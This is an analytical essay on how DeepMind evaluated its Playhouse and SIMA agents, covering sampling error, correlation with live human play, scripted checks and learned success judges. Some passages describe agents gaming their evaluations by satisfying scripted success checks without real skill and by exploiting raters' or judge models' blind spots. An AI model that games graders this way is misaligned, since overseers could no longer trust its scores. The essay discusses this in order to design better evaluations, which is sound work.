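Suppose that curating a scenario takes an hour and labelling a continuation takes 69 seconds. If 500 agents use the scenario, curation takes only 7 seconds per agent, and one continuation of each scenario is enough. If only five agents use it, the best number of continuations per scenario is four. When two agents are compared, pairing removes most of the variation between scenarios, so (1 − *r*)σ_b² replaces σ_b² and the best number rises from four to nine.

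By this calculation, DeepMind's ten continuations were too many for a suite that served over 500 agents. But the team also used them to study how consistently an agent succeeds, which a single continuation can't show. Even with ten, an agent whose true success rate on a scenario is 50% gets a score with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates of ρ settled after 8 to 16 trials per question on structured tasks but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning.

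A second rating of the same continuation improves precision the least, because it only averages out raters' mistakes. Rating a new continuation takes the same amount of rating time and also averages out the agent's randomness. Second ratings are still useful for measuring agreement or settling disputed cases, and they would also make sense where recordings are expensive, as with a physical robot.

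### Uneven difficulty and plateaus

The standard error describes the noise in a score, but researchers also need to know how much the score changes when an agent improves. This depends on how difficult the scenarios are. A scenario that both the old and the new agent always pass, or always fail, adds nothing to the difference between their scores.

A common model of test difficulty can illustrate this. Suppose an agent with ability *a* passes a scenario of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))). Let 96 of the 160 scenarios have difficulty 0 and the other 64 have difficulty 6, with nothing in between. As the agent's ability rises in equal steps, its expected pass rate changes as follows:

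| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 30% | 44% | 54% | 59% | 64% | 70% | 80% |

The first step raises the score by 14 points and the fourth by about 5, although the agent improves by the same amount both times. With a standard error of around 2 points, researchers would notice the first improvement immediately but could miss the fourth, and might abandon a training method that was working. If the scenarios were split evenly between difficulties 0, 3 and 6, the fourth step would add 11 points.

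The STS distinguished between a wide range of agents, whose scores spanned about 70 points. Agents of different ability could still get similar scores in parts of that range, and equal gaps in score don't necessarily mean equal gaps in ability. An improvement from 40% to 50% could be easier or harder than one from 60% to 70%.

Scenarios that every agent fails also cost money. Each needs ten labels per agent, which take up to 11 minutes of rating, or 95 hours over 500 agents. Some of this is worth paying for, because hard scenarios leave room for later agents to improve. A laboratory could leave out the hardest scenarios until an agent passes a quick trial on them, as long as it treats the set as a new version when it adds them.

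When a score stops rising, the team suggests checking the results by category to see whether the remaining gains are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across the suite. Most of its agents were bad at arranging objects, for example, while the best agent was very good at yes/no questions. But each category has only ten scenarios, so under the earlier assumptions the standard error is about 11 points for one agent's score in a category and 8 points for the difference between two agents. A breakdown by category can therefore show that an agent almost entirely lacks a skill, but it will usually not detect a 10-point improvement in it.

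## Whether the labels predict success with a live human

Even a very precise pass rate on recordings is only useful if it relates to what happens in live play. The claim that success labels predict live results can mean three things:

- The labels put agents in the same order as live evaluation does.
- The labels give an agent the same success rate as live evaluation does.
- The label on a single recording matches the verdict of the person who made the request.

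The labels can rank agents correctly even if the success rates are wrong. If the recorded scenarios are harder than what people usually ask for, every agent might score 20 points lower on them than in live play, and the ranking would not change. Success rates can also match when individual verdicts differ. If a setter and a rater each pass 59 of the same 100 interactions, they might agree on all 100 or on as few as 18.

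A researcher choosing between two training methods only needs the labels to rank them correctly. Deciding whether an agent is good enough to release requires an accurate success rate, and finding the particular interactions that disappointed people requires the label on each interaction to match the live person's verdict.

DeepMind's papers compare recorded and live results three times, and the comparisons test different claims:

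| Published | Who judged the live episodes | Order of agents | Success rate | Single interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Outside raters, from recordings | Tested on four agents | Tested | Not tested |
| May 2022 | Setters | Tested on about 19 agents | Not tested | Not tested |
| November 2022 | Setters | Tested on two pairs of training methods | Not tested | Not tested |

### Replayed and live episodes with the same raters

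The closest comparison of success rates is in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. Outside raters used the same screen to label replayed episodes and 27,895 live episodes with four agents. The best agent succeeded in 59.01% of its live episodes (±1.06) and 57.02% of its replayed ones (±0.89). The difference is 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4 if the episodes were independent. Having a live setter therefore probably made a small difference.

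Outside raters labelled both sets, so any strictness about shades of pink or toppled plants affected both success rates. The comparison tests whether an agent does as well with a replayed setter as with a live one, but not whether a rater agrees with the person who gave the instruction. If an agent lifts a blue keyboard when the setter meant the red aeroplane next to it, an outside rater might mark the episode a success, whether the setter was live or replayed, though the setter might have called it a failure.

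The close match may also be partly luck. A live setter could step out of the agent's way or choose a request that suited the agent, and both would raise the live rate. But a live setter could also end the episode after a mistake, which would lower the live rate by preventing some of the late successes that the 2020 rule allowed. The two-point difference is the net result of these effects, and it might have been larger with more patient setters or another agent.

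The four agents also came out in the same order live and replayed. Two unrelated measures would put four agents in the same order one time in 24, so this is some evidence that the labels rank agents correctly. But it was an easy test if, as seems likely, the four were the agents that had both vision and language. Their scores on replayed episodes were far apart, and the average of the six scripted probe tasks gives the same order:

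| Agent | Replayed episodes, labelled by raters | Average of six scripted probe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Same, trained without setter replay | 46.8% | 52.0% |
| Imitation with auxiliary tasks | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| Imitation only | 20.1% | 27.7% |

Scripted programs also passed this test, so it can't show that human labels are worth their cost. Log probability failed even this test, since the two best agents were worse at predicting human actions than the two trained only by imitation. The team needed more agents, including some of similar quality, to find out whether labels predict success better than programs do.

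### The rank correlation of 0.81

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares the STS with live evaluation across a larger group of agents. In the STS, outside raters judged recordings in which the requests were fixed and the setter was inactive. In live evaluation, the setter made new requests each time, responded to the agent, and judged the interaction. A strong correlation between the two measures would mean that these differences have little effect on how the agents rank.

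The team measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, you rank the agents by their live success rate, rank them again by their STS score, and take the difference *d* between each agent's two ranks. For *n* agents without ties, the correlation is

*r*ₛ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If there are five agents and the orders differ only by a swap of the second and third, Σ*d*² is 2, where *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks, and the correlation is 0.9. The correlation doesn't depend on the sizes of the scores, so it is evidence only about order.

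The correlation with live evaluation was 0.81 for the STS, 0.64 for the scripted probe tasks and 0.46 for log probability. The text doesn't state how many agents were compared, but the p-values suggest 19, since a correlation of 0.64 with a p-value of 0.003 and one of 0.46 with a p-value of 0.045 both fit that number.

With so few agents, the correlations are uncertain. Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*ₛ)/(1 − *r*ₛ)), gives an approximate interval. It turns 0.81 into 1.13, and the standard error of *z* is about √(1.06/(*n* − 3)), or 0.26 for 19 agents. The 95% interval for *z* is therefore 0.62 to 1.63, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.55 and 0.93.

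The table gives the same kind of interval for the other measures and expresses each correlation as two quantities that are easier to picture. The typical difference is the root mean square of *d*. The share of pairs is calculated by assuming that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Correlation with live evaluation | Approximate 95% interval | Typical difference in rank, out of 19 | Pairs of agents in the same order |
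|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.93 | 3.4 places | 81% |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.85 | 4.6 places | 73% |
| Log probability | 0.46 | 0 to 0.76 | 5.7 places | 66% |
| Random order | 0 | | 7.7 places | 50% |

If researchers picked two of these agents at random, the one with the higher STS score would also do better in live evaluation about four times out of five (69% to 89% of the time across the interval). Most of the exceptions would be pairs with similar scores, where choosing the wrong agent makes little difference. Such a measure is reasonable for discarding weak ideas, but not reliable enough for choosing between a laboratory's two best agents.

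The overlap between the intervals for the STS and the probe tasks doesn't settle which is better, because both correlations use the same agents and live scores. A test that accounts for this also requires the correlation between the STS and the probe tasks. If that correlation is 0.7, the advantage of the STS has a p-value of about 0.15. If the STS and log probability correlate at 0.5, the advantage of the STS over log probability has a p-value of about 0.04. The STS therefore probably ranks agents better than log probability does, but 19 agents are too few to show that it is better than the probe tasks.

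### The effect of very weak agents

Including very weak agents makes a high correlation easier to get. The agents the team describes include one without vision, one trained on a quarter of the data, one trained on a sixteenth, and one with 16 million parameters instead of MIA's 56 million. Almost any sensible measure would rank an agent that can't see near the bottom.

The STS could reach a correlation of about 0.51 across the 19 agents even if it couldn't rank the stronger ones, which are the ones worth choosing between. Suppose four agents are so weak that both measures put them in the last four places, in the same order, and the STS ranks the other 15 at random. The expected value of Σ*d*² for those 15 is 15 × (15² − 1)/6 = 560, so the correlation for all 19 would be about 1 − 560/1,140 = 0.51.

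The real correlation of 0.81 is well above that, so the STS presumably also distinguishes between better agents, but its correlation among them is likely to be lower. With the usual formula for a restricted range, a correlation of 0.81 in the whole group falls to 0.57 in a subgroup whose scores are half as spread out. The STS would then order 69% of pairs in that subgroup correctly, instead of 81%.

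The team noticed a similar problem with the automatic measures. Many of its good agents had nearly the same log probability, close to the highest achievable, so this measure was mainly informative about poor agents. The probe tasks also became less reliable once agents passed a certain level of competence. The team describes the STS as sensitive across its whole range. That would be its main advantage, because researchers spend most of their effort on agents that already work fairly well. The overall correlation doesn't test this directly. A separate correlation for the better half of the agents would, but that half has only nine or ten agents, so the estimate would be very imprecise.

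All the agents in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* were also variants of MIA. They differed in size, data and architecture, but all had learned from human play in the same environment and probably made similar kinds of mistakes. An agent that learned in another way might do much better or worse with a live person than its STS score suggests.

### Why log probability is a poor guide

Log probability counts every moment equally, like the imitation training it comes from. The team gives the example of an agent in a T-shaped maze, whose only real choice is at the junction. That choice barely affects the average over all its steps. Players in the Playhouse were idle 69% of the time on average, so an agent can raise its log probability by better predicting when a person will stand still, without getting better at picking up the right object.

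*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* shows that an agent's loss on held-out data can be a poor guide to how well it does with a live human. Agents that stopped training when this loss was lowest, which is standard practice in machine learning, always did worse in live evaluation than agents that trained for longer. Larger agents also did better live, although their held-out loss was hardly any lower.

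The two automatic measures might be more useful together. Their correlation was not significant (p = 0.35), which for 19 agents implies a correlation of about 0.23 in size. Since both relate to live results but hardly to each other, they must be measuring different things. If their correlation is about +0.23, the best weighted combination would correlate with live evaluation at about 0.72, not far below the STS's correlation, and would not need raters. However, choosing the weights on the same 19 agents would overstate how well the combination works, and good agents would still be hard to tell apart if both measures level off.

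### Choosing scenarios by their correlation

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out that researchers can raise the correlation by choosing or filtering test scenarios according to how they affect it, and even suggests that in this way they could construct an STS that is "as precise and accurate as one desires". The team selected its first set by category and difficulty, and does not describe filtering scenarios by their effect on the correlation.

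Filtering could easily go wrong with so few agents. There are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to choose 80 scenarios out of 160, and some of these subsets will rank 19 agents almost perfectly by chance. Such a subset could rank a new agent less accurately than the full set would. To avoid this, researchers could choose scenarios using one group of agents and calculate the correlation on another, preferably one trained later.

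A safer way to raise the correlation is to sample scenarios from ordinary recordings, which the team expected to track live evaluation better than scenarios picked to fill categories. The first set reached a correlation of 0.81 even though some of its scenarios were picked to fill categories.

### Agents that learned from human feedback

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2022) reports results from both kinds of evaluation for a new training method. The agent that learned from human judgements succeeded in 89% of live interactions, significantly more than the agent that had only learned by imitation. It also passed significantly more of the 162 harder scenarios. Two agents can be ranked in only two ways, so this agreement adds little evidence that the STS ranks agents correctly.

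The live result is more informative about the training method. Raters watching from the solver's camera supplied both the marks used to produce the agent's reward and the STS labels. The agent could therefore have improved on the STS by learning to look competent on video, without becoming more useful. Live setters, who knew what they had meant and watched from their own position in the room, also judged the new agent to be better. A laboratory that trains agents on raters' judgements needs this kind of check, because real improvement and behaviour that exploits the raters' blind spots can both raise an agent's STS score.

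The same paper treats an STS result as if it were a live one. The team used reinforcement learning to train another agent on the six scripted probe tasks, with the programs' own success checks as the reward. This agent did well on the probe tasks and poorly on the STS. The paper describes such agents as struggling when they interact with humans, but it bases this on STS results, and the agent never meets a live person in the STS. The conclusion is plausible, since an agent that has practised six kinds of templated request will probably struggle with other requests from live setters too. But it is a prediction from recorded results, so it isn't evidence that recorded and live results agree.

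### When live and recorded results disagreed

The clearest disagreement came from the experiment in which some agents had practised with a trained setter and others with replayed human setters. The team compared the two groups on three tests:

| Test | Agents that practised with a trained setter, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Live evaluation | Equally good |
| First set of STS scenarios | Equally good |
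| Harder set of STS scenarios | Significantly worse |

The team ran the live evaluation and the harder set before the first set. It suspected that the most challenging scenarios caused the disagreement and predicted that the gap would disappear on easier ones. The result on the first set confirmed this prediction.

The harder scenarios may have revealed a real weakness that live evaluation missed. Live setters usually make ordinary requests, and in the protocol of *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, they did not look for ways to make the agent fail. If one live request in ten were as hard as those in the harder set, and practice with a trained setter lowered an agent's success on such requests by 10 points, its overall live success rate would fall by only 1 point. The standard error of a difference between two live evaluations was at least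 about 0.8 points, so the team would usually not have detected the drop.

Alternatively, the harder scenarios may be a poor guide to live play because people chose requests that would challenge an agent. If people rarely make such requests, the live result is the right one for everyday use, and a team that relied on the harder scenarios would reject a training method that works.

The format of the test doesn't seem to explain the gap. Agents that had practised with replayed setters were used to a setter who doesn't react to them, as in the STS, but this should have helped them on the first set too, and it didn't. Impossible requests, such as eating fruit, can't explain the gap either, since both groups should fail them equally often.

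The evidence therefore favours a real difference in skill that shows only on hard requests. How much the difference matters depends on what people will ask of the agent. A live evaluation in which setters try to challenge both groups would test for it directly. If the agents that practised with a trained setter also did worse there, that would confirm the result from the harder scenarios.

The correlation of 0.81 with live evaluation applies only to the first 160 scenarios, not to the STS in general. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* justifies using the STS partly by this correlation, but uses 162 different scenarios. In the one comparison with results from both sets and from live evaluation, only the first set agreed with the live results, so each new version of the STS needs its own comparison with live play.

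### Success rates on the STS and in live play

A pass rate on the STS does not estimate the live success rate. People averaged 73% on the first set of scenarios but about 96% in live play. The second figure follows from the live rate of the best agent of November 2022, which was 89% and is given as 92% of the human rate in one passage and 93% in another.

Part of the gap comes from players who made no attempt, strict raters and tight deadlines on the STS. Live setters can also avoid requests that turn out to be impossible, or accept a result they consider good enough.

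Because of this gap, an agent's STS score relative to people doesn't carry over to live play either. In May 2022, the team's best agents roughly matched average people on the STS. Six months later, the agent that had learned from human feedback was still 7 or 8% below the human rate in live play. These were different agents, so the figures don't measure how far the two tests diverge, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent that matches people on the STS will also match them in live play.

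The mix of requests also affects the rate. The first set weighted its 16 categories equally, so a 30-point improvement at either arranging objects or lifting would add 30/16 = 1.9 points to an agent's STS score. If live setters made these requests as often as in the Playroom, the improvement at arranging, about one request in forty, would add 0.75 points to the agent's live rate, and the improvement at lifting, one request in seven, would add 4.3 points. Two agents with the same STS score could therefore have different live rates.

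Researchers could correct for this without new labels by weighting each category according to how often live setters ask for it. The result would still depend on only ten scenarios per category, and the weighting would not correct for strict raters or missing attempts.

### Predicting a single interaction

All of these comparisons involve rates over thousands of episodes, so they don't show whether a rater and a setter would agree about a particular interaction. The simplest test would be to have outside raters judge recordings of live interactions and compare their verdicts with the setters'.

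Setters and raters will probably disagree on some interactions because they have different information. A setter knows which object they had in mind and may have seen objects that never came into the agent's view. But a rater can go back and check which object the agent picked up, while a setter who was looking elsewhere has to guess. Researchers measuring agreement would also have to correct for chance, because a setter and a rater who each passed 59% of interactions at random would still agree on 52% of them.

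A scenario's pass rate is an even weaker guide to a single live attempt, because the agent's behavior varies between attempts. If an agent passes a scenario seven times out of ten, the best prediction for its next attempt is success, which will be wrong about 30% of the time. Across a whole test set, the maximum accuracy of such predictions depends on how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between scenarios. If that share is 40% and the overall pass rate is near 50%, someone who knew the agent's exact chance of success on every scenario would still predict only about 78% of single attempts correctly. This assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions. Predictions for live requests would be worse, because the requests are new.

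### Live evaluation as a standard

Live evaluation, the reference for these correlations, has its own faults. The team found that setters tended to give easier instructions to less competent agents. Suppose a weak agent succeeds at 70% of easy instructions and 20% of hard ones, and a strong agent at 90% and 60%. With equal numbers of easy and hard instructions, their success rates would be 45% and 75%. If setters respond to the weak agent's mistakes by making 70% of its instructions easy, its rate rises to 55%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20.

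When two agents are close, the same habit can reverse their ranking. Suppose one agent succeeds at 80% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and another succeeds at 82% and 42%. If setters make 60% of the first agent's requests easy but only 50% of the second's, the worse agent scores 64% and the better one 62%. The STS would probably rank these two agents correctly given enough scenarios, which would lower its correlation with live evaluation.

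A setter can adapt only after seeing the agent act, so the first instruction in each episode should be free of this bias if the setter doesn't know which agent is playing. The team ran about 2,200 live episodes per agent, so it could have compared agents on first instructions alone. The standard error of the difference would have been about 1.5 points, which is larger than with all 7,700 instructions but comparable to that of the STS.

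Live scores also vary between setters, and between sessions with the same setter. Some of this variation averages out over thousands of interactions, but drift doesn't, because all the setters may change together. As agents improve, setters may ask for more or become less forgiving, so an agent could score lower than an equally good one tested months earlier. Retesting an old, unchanged agent at regular intervals would show how much the standard had moved, much as reference episodes do for raters.

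Live evaluation also reflects how quickly an agent computes its actions, which the STS does not measure. A large, slow agent could therefore deserve a high STS score and still be tiresome to work with. The team's largest agent scored best on the STS but was too slow to test live, so its score could not be compared with a live result. Among the agents the team tested both ways, larger ones did better on both measures, so a faster version of the largest agent would plausibly do well live.

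Noise and drift in the live scores limit how strongly any test can correlate with them. If the same 19 agents were evaluated live twice, some months apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, even a recorded test that measured the agents' quality perfectly would be expected to correlate with the live scores at only √0.85 = 0.92. The observed 0.81 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.88 with the agents' true quality. If the two live evaluations agreed almost perfectly, the limit would be close to 1, and nearly all of the shortfall would be due to the STS. Repeating the live evaluation for a few agents of similar quality would show which case is closer to the truth, but would take about 183 hours per agent.

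## Dividing the judging between people, programs and trained models

Each additional agent a team tests requires more hours of human judging, whether live or from recordings. Once written, a program that reads positions from the simulator takes almost no further effort per episode. A neural network trained on raters' verdicts can label any number of recordings. Both can replace some human labels, but only on tasks where there is reason to believe they agree with people. DeepMind has combined all three methods since 2020, first in the Playroom and later in commercial video games.

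### Six tasks that a program can judge

The scripted probe tasks in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* are three instructions and three questions. Each episode starts in a randomly arranged Playroom. After a delay of up to ten seconds, the program fills in the object names and issues the request, and the solver has two minutes to complete it (30 seconds for the Go task). The team typically ran each trained agent 1,000 times per task.

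| Task | Request | What the program counts as success | People | Best agent | Agent without vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near the X | Solver comes within 1 metre of the X | 84% | 69% | 17% |
| Lift | Lift an X | Solver raises an X above 1 metre and picks up nothing else first | 93% | 79% | 0% |
| Position | Put an X near a Y | An X is within 1 metre of a Y at any moment | 65% | 37% | 2% |
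| Colour | What colour is the X? | Answer is on a list of accepted colours | 73% | 57% | 14% |
| Exist | Is there an X in the room? | Answer is the correct "yes" or "no" | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| Count | How many X are there in the room? | Answer is the correct number, from 0 to 5 | 85% | 28% | 28% |

The last column shows how well an agent can score by guessing. The best agent counted no better than an agent that could not see, because zero, one and two were the most common correct answers and both agents could learn to favour them. Correcting the Exist scores for guessing, with the sightless agent's 56% as the guessing rate, lowers the best agent's score from 72% to 36% and people's from 80% to 55%.

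Programs are well suited to controlled experiments. To test whether an agent could handle a combination of colour and object it had not seen in training, the team removed all 23,000 episodes that contained an orange duck from the training data, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. It then generated rooms containing an orange duck and ducks of other colours, and told the agent to lift an orange duck. The agent did almost as well as one trained on all the data. Raters could have judged these episodes too, but the team needed many rooms of one exact kind and the same check every time.

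The team also used the average probe score to choose between training runs and to decide when to stop training, so the programs influenced which agents the raters saw.

### Where to put the threshold

Someone has to decide how high an object must rise before a program counts it as lifted. The 2020 program required one metre. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* uses this task to illustrate how hard it is to choose a threshold, since the right height may depend on the object. A person who holds a teddy bear at waist height has surely lifted it, but may not have raised it one metre.

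The Position task's success check produces both false positives and false negatives. A solver that carries a ball past the bed succeeds as soon as the ball comes within a metre, even though it hasn't put the ball down. A player fails if they set the ball down 1.2 metres from the bed and stop because they think the task is done.

This helps to explain why people scored between 65% and 93% on such simple requests. They got no feedback from the program, so they stopped when they thought they had finished. On the Colour task, they may also have used colour words that the program did not recognise. An agent's probe score is therefore better compared with the human score than with 100%. The agent scored 37% on Position, which is 57% of the human score.

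With better thresholds, each probe would still take considerable work to write and refine, and researchers couldn't know whether a new one would track human judgement until they had built it. In the comparison with live evaluation, the probes as a group ranked agents only moderately well.

The team also used a less laborious program, which checked whether the first object the agent lifted in a replayed episode was the one the human solver had lifted. This check works for many instructions without a separate rule for each, but it penalizes an agent for choosing a different object that fits the request equally well, and it can't be used for instructions that involve no lifting. The team used it to track training and compare agents, not to estimate success rates.

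Probes also stop being informative if the agent learns to satisfy them while neglecting everything else. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* warns that one could design an agent that excels at a manipulation probe but can't use language. The agents that the team trained on the six programs' success checks did well on the probes but poorly on the STS, probably because their reward did nothing to preserve the skills that other requests need.

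### A model trained on raters' verdicts

A trained judge is a network that learns to predict the label a rater would give, so nobody has to write down a definition of "near". The team built one for the Playroom in 2020 and called it an evaluation model. Its input was the text of the instruction and 32 images from the solver's camera, evenly spaced from the instruction to the end of the episode. A text encoder and an image network turned these into lists of numbers, which a transformer (the type of network behind language models) combined into a probability of success, ŷ.

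Let *y* be 1 if the majority of raters had labelled the episode a success and 0 otherwise. Training adjusted the network to lower the binary cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[*y* ln ŷ + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − ŷ)].

If the model gives an episode a 90% chance of success, the loss is 0.11 when the raters passed it and 2.30 when they failed it, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident correct answer lowers it.

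The training episodes were all human attempts at instructions, and raters had passed 93% of them. A model could have got a low loss by predicting success nearly every time, so the team filled each training batch with equal numbers of successes and failures. It also swapped the instructions of some successful episodes and trained the model to tell which instructions matched the video. The swapped pairs supplied many more examples of behaviour that did not fit a request. This raised the model's score on the team's validation episodes by 3.38 points.

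On human episodes, the finished model had a balanced accuracy of 82.17%, compared with about 90% for additional human ratings. On episodes by the best agent, it reached only 62.47%, where guessing would give 50%.

One reason is that success came near the end of the human episodes, because setters stopped them once satisfied, but often much earlier in the agents' fixed-length episodes. The team trained another version to predict the moment of success as well as the verdict. It was slightly worse overall (75.84% against 76.08% on the validation score) but better at judging some of the agents.

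An early model for judging answers to questions did worse than the one for instructions. It ranked the agents in nearly the right order but overestimated their success rates, probably because people had given so few wrong answers for it to learn from.

### Poor on single episodes, useful for ranking

For instructions, the predicted success rates closely followed the raters'. A straight-line relationship accounted for 92% of the variation between agents, which ranged from almost random ones to human players (R² = 0.923). This seems hard to reconcile with the 62% balanced accuracy on the best agent.

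A model can match raters' overall success rate while mislabelling many episodes, partly because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose raters pass 57 of an agent's 100 episodes. A model that passes 39 of those 57 successes and wrongly passes 18 of the 43 failures also gives the agent a success rate of 57%, but it mislabels 36 episodes and its balanced accuracy is about 63%.

Even without such cancelling, a weak judge can rank agents if it labels enough episodes. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent, a balanced accuracy of 62.47% would shrink true differences to a quarter, so a 10-point gap would appear as 2.5 points. With 10,000 independent episodes per agent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, so the gap would still be detectable without human raters watching any episodes.

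But constant error rates can't explain the 2020 result. They would have squeezed the predicted success rates into a narrow band, whereas the team found a trend line with a slope close to one. The model must have passed more of a stronger agent's episodes for reasons beyond the agent's higher success rate. For example, to give the correct rate for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, at the same balanced accuracy, the model would have to pass 40% of the successes and 15% of the failures. For an agent that succeeds 57% of the time, it would have to pass 68% of the successes and 42% of the failures, making it almost three times as likely to pass a failure by the stronger agent.

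Some of these failures were probably near misses that were hard to tell from successes. The model may also have responded to signs of general competence, such as walking straight to an object and picking it up, which presumably went together with success among the team's agents. It could then greatly overestimate the success rate of an agent that moved smoothly but often chose the wrong object, and an agent trained to maximize the model's score could learn smooth movement first. The high R² does not rule this out, especially since the agents differed so widely in quality.

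### A vision-language model as the judge

A judging model trained only on household recordings learns only the words and objects in them. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* reports an attempt to overcome this limit with Flamingo, a model already trained on a huge collection of images and text. The researchers turned each judgement into a question about a video, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo to answer yes or no.

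The household data comprised 546,887 episodes from STS continuations and human play between September 2021 and April 2022, limited to tasks that required movement. The researchers cut these into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight images from each, and set the correct answer to "yes" if the clip ended after the moment of success that raters had marked. Where raters disagreed, the majority decided the label.

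They compared Flamingo with a specialised judge that the Playhouse researchers had built for the STS. It resembled the 2020 model and saw 32 images from the whole episode. The table gives balanced accuracy on three sets of test episodes:

| Test episodes | Specialised judge | Flamingo after training |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes from the same agents and tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents on familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
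| New agents on new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

People reached about 88% because of disagreement between raters. Flamingo without the household training scored 50% on all three sets.

On familiar tasks, both judges came close to people, even on recordings of agents that were new to the judges. A laboratory that kept using the same scenarios could therefore have labelled many of its new agents' recordings automatically. On new tasks, the specialised judge performed at chance level. The new instructions included "arrange 4 pointy objects in a square shape in the bed room", which also appears in the harder STS set of November 2022. The training data had contained arcs and triangles but no squares. Flamingo scored nine points higher, presumably because it had learned about words like "square" elsewhere. But at its score of 59.3%, a true 10-point gap between agents would shrink to about 2 points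 if the error rates were constant.

A team adds new scenarios to a test suite when agents have mastered the old ones. The trained judge is least reliable on these new scenarios, so the team needs people to judge episodes again, at least until it has enough new labels to retrain the model.

The researchers counted an episode as successful if Flamingo answered "yes" for any clip in it, which may also have reduced accuracy. If an unsuccessful episode has three clips and the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, the episode passes 14% of the time. Judging clips separately also fits the STS rule poorly. If an agent lifts the wrong object and then the right one, a rater may fail the episode because of the first lift, but a clip of the second lift alone looks like a success.

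Another experiment in the paper shows that broad pretraining made Flamingo less sensitive to a change in camera angle. The researchers tested the judges on video of a robot arm inserting or removing gears, filmed from the back of the workspace instead of the front. The specialised judges lost between 11 and 48 percentage points of balanced accuracy, while Flamingo lost between 5 and 8.

These results show why a trained judge's accuracy on familiar tasks is not enough evidence for using it on new ones. Flamingo dates from 2022, however, and a current model might perform differently on an unfamiliar household task.

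### Three kinds of check in commercial games

DeepMind next extended its work from the simulated house to commercial video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that sees the screen, controls the game by keyboard and mouse, and follows short instructions. SIMA played games such as the space exploration game *No Man's Sky* and the survival game *Valheim*, and also acted in research environments, including the Playhouse.

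Commercial games don't expose the positions of their objects and are hard to return to exactly the same state. The team started tasks from files that experts had saved while playing, a coarser version of STS scenarios. Loading each task was slow, and every running game needed its own graphics processor.

The instructions were hard to check as well. Abi Raad and colleagues give the examples "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" and "see if you can jump over this chasm", neither of which corresponds to anything a game records. They divided the judging according to what each environment made available:

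- In research environments, programs read the state of the world, as in the 2020 probes.
- In games with informative on-screen text, mainly *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, programs used text recognition to detect messages such as a notice that the player had collected wood. Some also checked which keys the agent had pressed.
- For everything else in the games, people watched recordings.

The raters were experienced players with at least 16 hours in the game they judged, because an outsider might not know how to verify success on instructions like "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing". The rules were stricter than those of the STS. Raters had to fail an agent that did something irrelevant before completing the task, even if the irrelevant action wasn't a wrong answer to the instruction. Some programs had a similar rule and ended the episode as a failure when the agent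 touched a distractor object.

Both rules make it harder for an agent to succeed without following the instruction. An agent that finds a knife, a carrot and a cutting board may cut the carrot whatever the user said. The team therefore tried to choose starting points that allowed several actions, and ideally to test more than one instruction from each.

### How SIMA 2 changed the programs

The successor, SIMA 2, contains a version of Google's Gemini model and can talk with the user and plan several steps. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner, Cordell and colleagues (2025) kept the three kinds of check but used programs much more, often with ten times as many programmed tasks as before. Programs judge tasks in eight commercial games by text, pixel colours and the agent's actions. Human raters judge tasks in six games (*Goat Simulator 3*, *Hydroneer*, *No Man's Sky*, *Satisfactory*, *Valheim* and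 *Wobbly Life*) when a programmed check would be hard to write.

The Playhouse, for which DeepMind developed the STS, is now one of the environments where programs judge success. Using programs takes few resources and gives repeatable results, but it limits the test to requests whose outcome the team can define in advance, such as "Lift the cube".

The team also changed the programs to catch accidental successes. Some now require a message to stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent that briefly opens the right menu by pressing random keys no longer passes. Others limit how many actions the agent may take after completing the task. This tests whether the agent notices that it has finished, which an STS success label doesn't measure. The team added chains of tasks in which the agent must complete every step to pass.

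These changes lowered the original SIMA's scores, so its 2024 scores can't serve as a baseline for SIMA 2. The team reran the original agent on the new suite to get one.

For the human baseline, experienced players attempted the same tasks under the same time limits as the agents. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and players often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection was slow, or the controls were fiddly. The team therefore also measured players without time limits.

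On the tasks that people judged, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to human players under the same limits. The pattern was similar on the automatically judged tasks. *SIMA 2* shows the average rates only as bars in a chart, without the figures.

After imitation learning, SIMA 2 practised by reinforcement learning on tasks with programmed success checks, like the household agents trained on the six probes. If it had only learned to satisfy those programs, its gain would probably have been much smaller on the human-rated tasks. The agreement between the two groups of tasks therefore suggests that it learned more than that, but the comparison is indirect because the groups contain different tasks. Having raters judge some of the recordings that programs had already scored would show directly how often raters and programs agree.

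Comparisons with people also need care because they depend on the time limit. According to *SIMA 2*, players more often failed because they ran out of time, while agents more often failed because they explored badly. A longer limit would therefore help players more and widen the gap, even if the agent stayed the same.

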